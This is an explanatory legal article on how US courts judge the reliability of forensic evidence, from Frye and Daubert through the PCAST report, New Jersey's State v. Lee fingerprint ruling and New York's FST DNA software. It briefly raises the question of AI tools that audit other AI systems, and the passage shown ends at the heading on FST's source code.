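# Admissibility standards for AI-generated forensic evidence and for AI systems that audit other AI systems

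## How courts decide whether scientific evidence may be heard

Admissibility standards are the legal rules a judge uses to decide whether a jury may hear an item of evidence. For scientific evidence in the United States, the main issue is reliability. The party offering the evidence, called the proponent, has to persuade the judge that the underlying method works well enough for the use at hand, and the opponent tries to show that it does not. Judges and lawyers developed these standards around human experts such as toxicologists, engineers and fingerprint examiners. Much forensic work now relies on software, including programs that separate mixed DNA samples, match faces and flag forged recordings, and some of these programs are artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Outside the courts, AI developers and the bodies that oversee them have begun using AI systems to examine other AI systems.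 Someone has to decide how far to trust the results, and courts have about a century of experience with that kind of decision.

### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is separate from weight, which is how much the factfinder (usually a jury) believes the evidence. The advisory committee's notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) give the example of an expert who has enough material to support an opinion but has not read every study on the subject. The unread studies affect the opinion's weight, so the opponent can raise them in cross-examination and the jury can decide how much they matter. If the expert doesn't have enough material to support the opinion, it is inadmissible and the jury should never hear it.

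Lawyers call the judge's role "gatekeeping". Judges screen experts partly because experts, unlike other witnesses, may give opinions about events they never saw. Jurors also may not know enough to tell when a method is unsound, or when an expert has claimed more than the method can support. The standard for admission is not especially high. The party offering the expert must show that the opinion is reliable, but not that it is correct, so a judge can properly admit two experts who contradict each other. The committee observed in 2000 that judges rarely reject expert testimony, and the Supreme Court has described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional way to challenge evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

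### Frye and general acceptance

For most of the twentieth century, the leading test came from a murder appeal. In November 1920, a gunman killed R. W. Brown, a Washington doctor and insurance company president. The following summer James Alphonso Frye, whom police had caught forging a signature on a government check, confessed to the killing, then retracted his confession. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), he told his lawyers he had confessed only because he expected a share of the reward money. His alibi failed, so his lawyers relied on William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who had devised a lie test based on systolic blood pressure. The theory was that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. Marston tested Frye in jail and concluded that the retraction was true. The trial judge would not let the jury hear this evidence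 and refused an offer to repeat the test in front of them. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

The District of Columbia's appeals court affirmed the conviction in December 1923. The judges wrote that a "twilight zone" lies between the experimental and demonstrable stages of a discovery. To leave it, a principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They thought Marston's test had not gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. *Proving Frye as a Matter of Law, Science, and History* (Lepore, 2015) reprints the opinion in full.

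The judges cited no precedent and never explained what general acceptance meant. Lepore suggests that they may have wanted to write as little as possible because Marston was under federal indictment for fraud when they ruled (prosecutors dropped the charges a month later). This is conjecture, since the judges didn't mention the indictment in their opinion. Because the test is vague, a judge who applies it has to pick the relevant field and decide how much agreement is enough. In 1927 the legal scholar C. T. McCormick, whose survey Lepore describes, asked 88 members of the American Psychological Association whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and jurors to consider. Eighteen said yes, thirteen said no, and seven were doubtful, which probably falls short of general acceptance. A bigger problem is that a poll like this doesn't measure how often the tests are wrong.

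Each state sets the rules of evidence for its own courts. Most have adopted something closer to the federal approach, but a minority still follow Frye, including large states such as New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania. The same program can therefore be subject to one test in a Brooklyn state court and another in the federal court a few streets away. The states that kept Frye generally apply it only to new scientific techniques.

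### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

The federal approach dates from 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit over whether a drug had caused birth defects. The Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had displaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to assess reliability for themselves. The Court suggested that they consider whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it, which was the *Frye* test. The Court did not intend these factors as a checklist.

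In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals in transformer oil. He also smoked and had a family history of cancer, according to the LSU Law Center's case summary, *Evidentiary rulings under Daubert standard are to be reviewed*. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, so in close cases the ruling stands. It also said a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

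In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court extended gatekeeping from scientists to every kind of expert. After a fatal blowout, an engineer named Dennis Carlson inspected the tire by eye and by touch. His rule was that if he could not find at least two of four signs of misuse, a defect must have caused the failure. The trial judge excluded his testimony and the Supreme Court agreed. Carlson claimed to read fine differences in tread wear, yet he could not tell from the same tread whether the tire had gone 10,000 miles or 50,000. The justices accepted that experts can often identify tire abuse by looking. But the trial judge had to decide whether Carlson's version of the method could reliably establish why this particular tire failed, and an expert's own word (*ipse dixit*) was not enough to show that it could.

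The justices also pointed out in *Kumho Tire* that general acceptance does little to show that evidence is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and they gave astrology as an example. The Frye test can therefore admit an old technique that practitioners have always accepted but whose accuracy they have never measured. It can also exclude a sound new technique until its field accepts it.

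### Rule 702 as it now stands

Congress and the courts have since written most of this into Federal Rule of Evidence 702. In its current form, in force since December 1, 2023, the rule lets a qualified expert testify only if the proponent persuades the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true:

(a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the factfinder understand the evidence or settle a fact in dispute;

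(b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";

(c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods"; and

(d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case.

"More likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard of proof, which lawyers also call a preponderance of the evidence. On paper, it had always applied to these requirements, but many judges had been treating (b) and (d) as matters of weight and letting weak testimony go to the jury. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by Daniel Capra, the advisory committee's reporter, explains that the standard was hard to find. A judge had to follow a footnote in Daubert to an earlier case, which interpreted a rule that stated no standard of proof. The committee therefore added the standard to the text of Rule 702.

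The other change, in (d), came from concerns about forensic science. A 2016 report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, like the 2009 National Academies critique, questioned how much testing lay behind common forensic methods. In a digest of cases that Capra gave the committee, forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal decisions. He also drafted a rule for forensic evidence alone, which would have required a proponent to prove through empirical studies that the method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its purpose. The committee rejected it, partly because nobody could say exactly what "forensic" covered and partly because singling out one group of experts seemed unfair. An explicit ban on overstatement also failed, with the Department of Justice leading the opposition.

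The committee did adopt a small change of wording. Instead of requiring that the expert has "reliably applied" the method, the rule now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application, which lets a judge exclude a conclusion that goes beyond its basis. In the accompanying note, the committee advised that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. This is not a condition of admission, so a federal judge can still admit evidence from a method whose error rate nobody has measured. Capra himself calls the change "subtle" and subtle rulemaking "problematic".

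### Authentication, a lower hurdle

Evidence also has to be authentic, meaning that it is what the proponent claims it is, such as a recording of a particular phone call or a printout from a particular machine. Authenticity is much easier to show, because Rule 901(a), as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of it. The judge does not have to believe that the item is genuine, only that a reasonable jury could, and the jury then decides for itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes persistent confusion between this standard and the stricter preponderance standard, which the committee has proposed writing into the general rule on admissibility as well.

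Rule 901(b)(9) lists a way to authenticate an item that seems designed for computers: evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The provision sits oddly among rules about whether a document is genuine, because accuracy is a question of reliability. Evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants it repealed for that reason. The committee has conceded that it is an odd fit but has kept it because proponents may need it for simple instruments such as electric scales.

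It is hard to tell how much the provision matters in practice. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) reviews federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and finds only nineteen that discuss it. The proponent had relied on the provision in only two of them. Nearly all nineteen involved phones, computers, tracking devices or similar electronics, and none involved a scale. Some judges read the word "accurate" strictly. For example, a federal court in Mississippi refused to treat a delivery truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The sample is small, and it is skewed because undisputed authentication seldom produces a written ruling.

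For AI, the provision matters because it may offer a way around Rule 702. If an expert relies on a program's output, Rule 702 applies to the expert. If a technician who only ran the program offers the same output, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies, and the proponent can argue that authentication is enough. Furman's committee drafted its proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Marston had seen the danger with his own test. He warned McCormick against treating it as a "penny-in-the-slot answer" and wanted courts to admit it only through an expert's testimony.

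### What an error rate can and cannot establish

Of the Daubert factors, the error rate applies most directly to machines as well as people. Researchers measure it with a validation study, in which they test the method under stated conditions on samples whose correct answers (the ground truth) they already know. Validation studies that only count wrong answers, without considering how the examiner or program reached them, are called error-rate studies, or black-box studies in forensics.

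Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, explains how DNA software is tested for errors. Laboratory staff mix DNA from several known people and run the program on the mixture. A false positive is a result that points to someone whose DNA was not in the mixture, and a false negative is one that points away from someone whose DNA was. His court concentrates on false positives when it considers error rates, which makes sense in a criminal trial, where that mistake can help convict an innocent person. Marston's lie detection test was vulnerable to both errors. Around the time of Frye's trial, John Larson, a pioneer of police lie detection, wrote to Marston about what amounted to false negatives, people in his own records who had lied with no appreciable change in blood pressure.

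A method's false-positive rate is the share of cases without a feature in which the method reports the feature anyway. It is easy to confuse with the chance that a given report is wrong, which can be much higher. For example, a detector might catch 90% of forged files and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones. If it is run on 1,000 files, ten of them forged, it will flag about nine forgeries and about ten genuine files, so more than half of the files it flags will be genuine.

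The size of the study also matters. Suppose a face-matching program makes no false matches in 300 trials on pairs of photographs of different people. Its measured false-positive rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A program with a true rate of 0.5% would still make no errors in 300 trials about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against a rate of that size.

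Statisticians deal with this by reporting an upper confidence bound. The 95% bound is the error rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no errors, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A study with 300 error-free trials therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. With 30 error-free trials the bound is nearly 10%, and supporting a claim of one error in a million would take about three million. A single error in the 300 trials raises the bound to roughly 1.6%.

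Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that every trial is informative and relevant to the case. Only trials on different people can reveal a false match, so if half of the 300 pairs had shown the same person, the bound would double to 2%. Re-running near-copies of one photograph increases the number of trials but adds little information. And if the test pictures are sharp and the picture in the case comes from a dim security camera, the bound doesn't apply to the comparison before the court. Carlson's tire raises the same difficulty, since a method may work in general and fail on the item in dispute.

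Lawyers could question Carlson, and his own answers did much to undermine his testimony. Furman notes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so the proponent of its output has to rely more on validation studies, documentation and access for the other side. The same applies when one party uses an AI system to explain or attack another system's output. Such a system can produce a false positive that discredits a sound method or a false negative that clears a faulty one. Disputes over forensic software and newer experiments with AI auditors therefore both raise the question of what should count as a showing of reliability when the method, or the tool used to critique it, is an AI system.

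## The 2009 National Academies report and the New Jersey fingerprint case

Courts in the United States have admitted fingerprint evidence since about 1910, but researchers did not publish a large test of how often examiners are wrong until 2011. Several other forensic methods have a similar history. Police laboratories developed them to solve cases, judges admitted them, and later judges followed the earlier rulings. Two national reports, in 2009 and 2016, questioned whether anyone had shown that these methods worked. In June 2026, the reports led New Jersey's highest court to order a full hearing on fingerprint comparison, which the state's courts had accepted for more than a century.

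### What the 2009 committee found

A committee formed at Congress's request wrote the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a biostatistician, led it. The committee examined methods that claim to trace a fingerprint, hair, bullet or bite mark to one person or object. It concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to make such a link consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Nuclear DNA comes from the cell nucleus and differs between almost all people except identical twins. DNA analysts also had population data to calculate how often a profile would match by chance, and examiners in the other fields had nothing comparable.

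Fingerprint examiners usually follow a procedure called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner analyzes the latent print (the impression left at the scene), compares it with a known print and evaluates whether both came from the same finger. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion. The National Academies committee thought this procedure too loose to ensure that two examiners would reach the same conclusion, partly because no common standard set how many features had to match. It accepted that there was scientific support for the idea that each person's fingerprints are unique. But an examiner may be unable to tell two people's prints apart when one print is a smudged fragment. The committee also rejected the claim that the method had an error rate of zero.

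The National Academies report also called the courts "utterly ineffective" at dealing with methods that practitioners had never validated. Trial judges seldom excluded forensic evidence offered by prosecutors, and appeals courts seldom overturned their rulings. The committee doubted that better rulings alone would fix the problem, because judges and lawyers usually lack scientific training and courts decide one case at a time.

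Most of its thirteen recommendations therefore went to Congress and the laboratories. The main one was to create an independent National Institute of Forensic Science, which Congress never did. Most public crime laboratories still answer to police or prosecutors, as they did in 2009, although Houston and Washington, D.C., set up independent ones. The federal government took smaller steps, creating an advisory National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Justice Department let lapse in 2017, and committees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that write standards for each discipline. Compliance with those standards is mostly voluntary. The committee's call for research on accuracy had more effect, at least for fingerprints.

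### How PCAST made the criticism testable

The 2009 committee had found that evidence was missing. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) specified what evidence was needed, so that a given method could pass or fail.

The council distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case can use the method reliably, did so, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. These correspond to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702, on reliable methods and their reliable application.

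Researchers can check each step of a method whose steps are fully defined. Fingerprint comparison depends on an examiner's judgment, so PCAST called for error-rate studies using pairs of prints whose sources the researchers know. PCAST did not accept long experience as a substitute. An examiner who wrongly identifies someone in a real case may never find out, and so can work for thirty years without knowing their own error rate.

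By this standard, PCAST found that bite-mark analysis was invalid and that firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed. It also had reservations about the analysis of complex DNA mixtures. It found fingerprint comparison "foundationally valid", but with a substantial false-positive rate that was probably higher than many jurors would expect.

### The two fingerprint studies

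PCAST based that warning on the only two studies it considered properly designed to measure the method's validity. The FBI Laboratory sponsored one after its examiners wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The Miami-Dade police laboratory ran the other with federal funding.

| | FBI study (2011) | Miami-Dade study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
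| Examiners | 169 | 109 |
| Conclusive comparisons of prints from different sources | 3,628 | 995 |
| False positives | 6 | 42 |
| Observed false-positive rate | 0.17%, or 1 in 604 | 4.2%, or 1 in 24 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.33%, or 1 in 306 | 5.4%, or 1 in 18 |

The often-quoted figures of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 are upper bounds. The 3/n rule for calculating such bounds applies only to a study with no errors. With six errors, the 3 is replaced by about 11.8, which divided by 3,628 gives 0.33%, or about 1 in 306.

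PCAST counted only comparisons in which the examiner reached a conclusion. Both research teams also reported lower rates, 0.1% and 3%, that included inconclusive answers in the total. PCAST's choice makes sense for a criminal trial, because an examiner who can't decide will rarely testify that the print is the defendant's.

The observed rates differ by a factor of about 25. One possible reason is that 35 of the 42 Miami-Dade errors looked like clerical slips, though the researchers couldn't be sure. PCAST refused to drop them because examiners can make clerical slips in real cases too. Without them, the study would have had seven errors in 960 comparisons and an upper bound of about 1 in 73, which is still far from the infallibility that examiners used to claim.

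### Objections from prosecutors and examiners

NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, pointed out that the PCAST report does not bind prosecutors or courts. A judge can still find the report's reasoning persuasive.

The Justice Department and many forensic practitioners objected to the standard. They did not accept that error-rate studies were the only way to validate a method based on judgment, and they doubted that a rate from one study could apply to every laboratory and examiner. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) answered that only testing how often examiners get the right answer can show how reliable such a method is. The dispute continued, and in 2018 Ted Hunt restated the department's position in an article listed in the index of responses to PCAST kept by the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016).

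The doubt about a single error rate is partly justified. Philip Kellman and colleagues tested 56 examiners in 2014 and recorded false positives in 3% of comparisons, but they warned against treating that as the field's error rate because some prints are much harder to compare than others. This is a reason to test more kinds of prints, but it doesn't support relying on a method that nobody has tested. There is also good evidence that examiners are skilled. In a 2011 study that prosecutors often cite, Jason Tangen and colleagues found that trained examiners made false matches 0.68% of the time and novices 55% of the time. PCAST did not use the study to estimate error rates because the task did not resemble casework.

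### The prints from the Wing King

Early on September 28, 2018, someone climbed through a kitchen window of the Wing King restaurant in Moorestown, New Jersey, and left with $168 in change. Two nights later, an intruder in a two-tone sweatshirt similar to the first intruder's entered the restaurant and lifted the cash register but got nothing. A detective recovered one latent print from a pizza oven and four from the bottom of the register.

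The state laboratory ran all five latent prints through the Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), software that searches a database for the known prints most similar to a latent one. The search produced a hit on French Lee, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. French G. Lee* (2026). Lieutenant Michael Wiltsey of the county prosecutor's office then compared the latent prints with Lee's by ACE-V. He counted between 18 and 34 matching points for each and concluded that Lee was the source of all five. No other evidence tied Lee to the burglaries, and his lawyer told jurors that the man on the security video was white or possibly Hispanic, and was not Lee.

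The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Supplemental Brief on Behalf of Defendant-Respondent* (2025) adds that Wiltsey made his comparison only after AFIS had proposed Lee and a grand jury had indicted him. Nobody asked Wiltsey to compare the other candidates from the search. The New Jersey Attorney General's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026) says in reply that Wiltsey knew only the case name and type of crime and had not seen the video. This would have kept some biasing information from him, but he still had only one suspect's prints to compare.

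Wiltsey also testified that he had never seen a verifier refute the first examiner's finding. The first examiners may always have been right, but Lee's lawyer, citing PCAST, argued that verifiers know the first examiner's conclusion, which may make them more likely to agree.

A further difficulty is that a database search picks out the prints most like the latent one. If the true source is not in the database, the top candidate may be an innocent person with a very similar print. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender cites a 2020 study by Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu in which examiners made false matches on two sets of such lookalikes 15.9% and 28.1% of the time. The FBI researchers had tried to account for this problem by choosing pairs comparable to the results of a search of 58 million people, so their much lower rate is also relevant. The evidence against Lee was also stronger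 than a single lookalike, since the latent prints appeared to match four of his fingers. Four accidental resemblances would be unlikely if the comparisons were independent, but one examiner made them all against the same man's prints.

### A hundred years of precedent

In February 2023, before trial, Lee's lawyer cited the 2009 and 2016 reports in asking the judge to exclude the fingerprint testimony. The lawyer told the judge that the two studies showed error rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, which are the upper bounds. On appeal, prosecutors quoted the observed rates of 1 in 604 and 1 in 24 and left out the upper bounds.

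The judge denied the motion without a hearing. New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for over 100 years, several federal courts had found ACE-V reliable, and Lee had cited no case holding otherwise. Both sides had agreed no hearing was necessary, and the defense had no expert to call. The jury convicted Lee of both burglaries, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. In April 2025 an appeals court reversed the convictions, partly because the trial judge had relied on history instead of assessing the method. The state took the case to the New Jersey Supreme Court.

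The governing law had recently changed. New Jersey criminal courts used the Frye test until 2023, when the state's Supreme Court replaced it in *State v. Olenowski* with an approach based on the Daubert factors. The case concerned police officers who testify as experts on whether a driver is on drugs. The court had moved away from Frye's general acceptance standard in civil cases in 2018. In *Olenowski* it left earlier Frye rulings in place but said judges should reassess a method if "the scientific reliability underlying the evidence has changed".

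The two sides disagreed about what that exception required. In the New Jersey Attorney General's *Supplemental Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (2025), prosecutors argued that Lee had to show a material change in the science and had not. They said PCAST itself had found fingerprint comparison valid, so its error rates bore on the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility, and could be raised on cross-examination. They also warned that a hearing could be long, noting that the hearings in *Olenowski* had taken 42 days. The defense replied that no New Jersey court had ever examined the method at a hearing, so there was no finding of reliability that new science could change. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice filed a brief supporting Lee. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's summary, the center argued that a great deal had changed since judges admitted fingerprints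 based on past acceptance, and it cited accuracy studies and errors that had become public.

The New Jersey precedents for admitting fingerprint evidence were weak. In the first, *State v. Cerciello* (1914), the judges relied on a Latin maxim that people skilled in an art are to be believed. That is close to accepting an expert's word alone, which the U.S. Supreme Court found insufficient in *Kumho Tire*. In 1967 the state's highest court wrote of the "unquestioned value" of fingerprints, but the case was about blood and voice tests, and nobody had challenged fingerprint evidence. Twenty years later the same court found voiceprint analysis insufficiently reliable.

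Both sides cited Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke who collected 316 rulings on fingerprint evidence since Daubert. Prosecutors stressed that no jurisdiction excludes fingerprint evidence, and that the only two trial judges to rule against it had their decisions withdrawn or vacated. The defense stressed that 241 of the 316 rulings relied on earlier precedent or on judicial notice, in which a judge accepts a fact as too well established to need proof, leaving at most 75 in which the judge looked at the evidence independently. Rulings that follow precedent add to the number of favorable decisions but provide no new information about whether examiners are right.

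The best counterexample is *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), in which a federal trial judge heard eleven experts over five days. The appeals court agreed that the evidence was admissible and inferred a "very low" error rate from decades of use. But neither error-rate study existed yet, and decades of use can't reveal an error rate when nobody knows the right answer in most cases. Fingerprint comparison may well be reliable enough for court, and the later studies give some reason to think so, but past acceptance by judges is not evidence of its reliability.

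### The order for a hearing

On June 29, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the trial judge should have held a hearing. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner wrote that Lee had raised "legitimate issues that warrant further evaluation". All four federal appeals decisions that prosecutors had cited at trial predated the PCAST report, and two predated the 2009 report, so those judges could not have considered the later error rates. The trial judge had a duty to assess reliability even though the lawyers had agreed to skip a hearing. Rabner also criticized the defense for asking a judge to bar long-accepted evidence without having witnesses ready.

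The court took no position on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable. It ordered a hearing before a Special Adjudicator, who will take expert testimony and report on whether the evidence at Lee's trial meets the *Olenowski* standard. If it does, the adjudicator must also consider what limits should apply to such evidence and whether judges should give juries new instructions about it. Lee's conviction remains in place for now, but it can't stand if the court eventually finds the evidence unreliable, because there was no other basis for the conviction.

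In a separate order the same day, the New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled Carmen Messano, a retired appeals judge, to serve as Special Adjudicator from September 1, 2026, to March 1, 2027, or until further order. No findings were public as of early December 2026. In August 2026, Connecticut's highest court reversed a murder conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had refused to hear a challenge to gunshot residue evidence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science*.

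Lee mainly challenged the human examiner. AFIS had selected the person whose prints Wiltsey examined, yet the trial judge admitted the evidence without asking how often the software returns the wrong person.

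## New York's DNA program and the flaw found in its source code

The National Academies committee exempted nuclear DNA analysis from its criticism in 2009, but mixtures of several people's DNA are much harder to interpret than DNA from one person. If three people have touched a handlebar, an analyst may be unable to tell whose DNA is whose, and many laboratories now use software to weigh the possibilities. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, among the first American laboratories to use such software, launched its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2011. In 2016, a federal judge gave a defense expert access to the program's source code, the human-readable text programmers write. The expert found that FST sometimes left part of the DNA evidence out of its calculation, a step missing from the laboratory's published account of the program.

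### From DNA to peaks on a graph

Forensic laboratories examine a small set of places on the genome, called loci, where a short sequence of DNA repeats. The number of repeats in these sequences, known as short tandem repeats, varies from person to person (Murphy, 2024, *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code*). Each variant is called an allele. People inherit one from each parent, so a profile at one locus is a pair of numbers, such as 11,15. New York's laboratory used 15 loci. In *People v Collins*, a ruling on FST, Brooklyn trial judge Dwyer (2015) put the odds against two unrelated people sharing the same numbers at all 15 loci at well over a trillion to one.

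Technicians copy the DNA many times and run it through a machine that sorts the copies by length and plots a graph with a peak for each allele. One person's DNA produces one or two peaks at a locus. Three people's DNA can produce up to six, and the peaks aren't labeled by person. Someone who left much more DNA than the others will have taller peaks, but this doesn't help when the amounts are similar.

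Very small DNA samples give less reliable results. The laboratory wanted at least 100 picograms for its standard test, about the amount in 16 cells. With less, it ran 31 copying cycles instead of 28. Each cycle doubles the DNA, so the extra three gave analysts about eight times as much material, but they also magnified random errors. An allele that copying misses in the early cycles may never show up, which analysts call drop-out. Contamination can add a peak that doesn't belong, which they call drop-in. Copying also creates false "stutter" peaks next to real ones. If one of the suspect's alleles is missing from the results, he may not have contributed to the sample, or the test may have failed to detect the allele.

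### The likelihood ratio, worked at one locus

Probabilistic genotyping software compares two explanations of the peaks. The prosecution hypothesis is that the suspect contributed to the mixture. The defense hypothesis is usually that an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead. The program calculates how probable the observed peaks would be under each hypothesis, then divides the prosecution figure by the defense figure to get the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favors the prosecution hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favors the defense hypothesis.

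Suppose a swab from a victim's sleeve shows alleles 11, 12 and 15 at one locus. Everyone agrees that the victim, who is 11,12, and one other person contributed. The suspect is 12,15. If alleles never drop in or out, the victim and the suspect together would always produce exactly these alleles, so the probability of seeing them is 1 under the prosecution hypothesis that the suspect was the other contributor.

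Under the defense hypothesis, the stranger must have a 15 and can't have any allele besides 11, 12 and 15. Suppose that 20% of the alleles in the population at this locus are 11s, 30% are 12s and 10% are 15s. The chance that a stranger fits is the sum of three possibilities:

- 15,15: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- 11,15: 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04
- 12,15: 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06

(The 2 appears because the 15 could come from either parent.) The total is 0.11, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.11, or about 9.

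Suppose the suspect is 15,16 instead. There is no peak at 16, so without drop-out he could not be the source. Assume that each of the second contributor's alleles has an independent 10% chance of dropping out, and that the victim's never do. Under the prosecution hypothesis, the probability of the peaks is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Under the defense hypothesis it is about 0.107, since the stranger might also have an allele that dropped out. The ratio is about 0.84, slightly in the suspect's favor. With a drop-out rate of 30%, the same peaks give a ratio of about 2.2, which counts against him. The result depends on the drop-out rate, which someone has to estimate and build into the program.

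The program treats the loci as independent, so it multiplies their ratios together. Fifteen loci with a ratio of 9 each would give about 200 trillion. Adding a locus with a ratio of 0.1 would cut that tenfold, and adding one with a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged.

### Why the ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the evidence. To calculate how probable either hypothesis is, one also needs the odds before the DNA result, based on everything else in the case. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the result.

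In Dwyer's case, the laboratory reported that the DNA on one handlebar of a bicycle was 972,000 times more probable if Jaquan Collins and two unknown people had left it than if three unknown people had. If Collins had been one of a million people equally likely to have left the DNA before this result, the odds that he left it would have been 1 to 999,999. Multiplying by 972,000 raises them to about 0.97 to 1, a probability of 49%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to ten people, the same ratio would put the probability above 99.99%. Both figures are probabilities that Collins left the DNA, not that he is guilty, because he could have touched the bicycle without committing a crime.

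The ratio is easy to misinterpret. Dwyer himself described its top half as "the chance that the prosecution hypothesis is true". In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that the ratio "effectively compares the probability of his guilt against a presumption of innocence". Both descriptions confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis itself.

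### A change made after FST's approval

Adele Mitchell and Theresa Caragine led the development of FST. To set the drop-in and drop-out rates, the laboratory tested more than 2,000 samples from known donors and counted the errors. It then used FST to compare 480 known mixtures with more than 1,200 people who had not contributed to them. Of over half a million comparisons, 163 gave a ratio above 1, a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, according to Chun (2023) in *People v Burrus*, a later Brooklyn ruling. That rate is low, but the comparisons were far from independent. An expert told Dwyer that the mixtures came from only 61 people. The expert added that just 11 of the mixtures combined people of the same race, who are more likely to share alleles and so cause false positives.

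A subcommittee of DNA experts recommended FST in October 2010, and New York's Commission on Forensic Science approved it that December. The laboratory launched it on April 7, 2011. The next day, staff learned of a case with a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative. Mitchell told everyone to stop using the program. A programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a few words of code, and FST was using the wrong drop-out rates for some amounts of DNA.

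The laboratory restored the code, and Mitchell added a rule. If the population frequencies of the alleles seen at a locus added up to 0.97 or more, FST would give that locus a ratio of 1, which removed it from the calculation. The laboratory reran some of the earlier samples and tested 1,246 non-contributors, but it did not repeat the full validation. Its published description of FST did not mention the rule, and the program did not notify users when it applied the rule.

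A locus like this usually reveals little, since almost anyone's alleles would be among those seen. But if the suspect has a rare allele that is not among them, the locus is evidence in his favor, and the rule discards it. In other cases the rule discards evidence against him.

### The ruling in People v. Collins

In August 2010 a man on a bicycle shot at Joshua Hamilton in Brooklyn, then fled without the bicycle. Police swabbed the handlebars, and prosecutors charged Collins. Lawyers for Collins and for Andrew Peaks, a defendant in an unrelated sexual assault case, argued that FST failed the Frye test. Dwyer said his job was "counting scientists' votes" rather than deciding who was right. After a long hearing he excluded the FST results in both cases, announcing his decision in November 2014 and publishing his reasons in July 2015.

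The defense witnesses included Bruce Budowle, a former FBI scientist who had helped design the national DNA database, and Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted to approve FST as a member of the state subcommittee and later changed his mind. They objected that FST based its drop-out rate on the total amount of DNA, a measurement that could be off by 30%. The laboratory had also measured its rates on pristine samples, whereas DNA at crime scenes degrades.

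The laboratory answered that it had deliberately lowered its drop-out rates to make FST conservative, so that any error would favor the defendant. But lowering the rates doesn't always favor the defendant. In the invented example, it helps the 15,16 suspect, whose second allele is missing, but cutting the rate from 30% to 10% raises the ratio for the 12,15 suspect, whose alleles are both present, from about 7.3 to 8.4. Budowle testified that the adjustment could go "in the opposite direction", and Dwyer found no studies showing that FST consistently underestimated the ratio for innocent suspects.

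Dwyer also called FST a "black box", because only the laboratory could run it. The defense couldn't find out how the result would change if the mixture contained DNA from four people instead of three, or if the other contributor was the defendant's brother. Both sides accepted that FST performed its calculations correctly, although the 0.97 rule had been in the code since 2011.

Other trial judges counted the votes differently. In *People v Lopez*, for example, a Bronx judge declined to follow Dwyer's ruling on FST.

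### What the source code revealed

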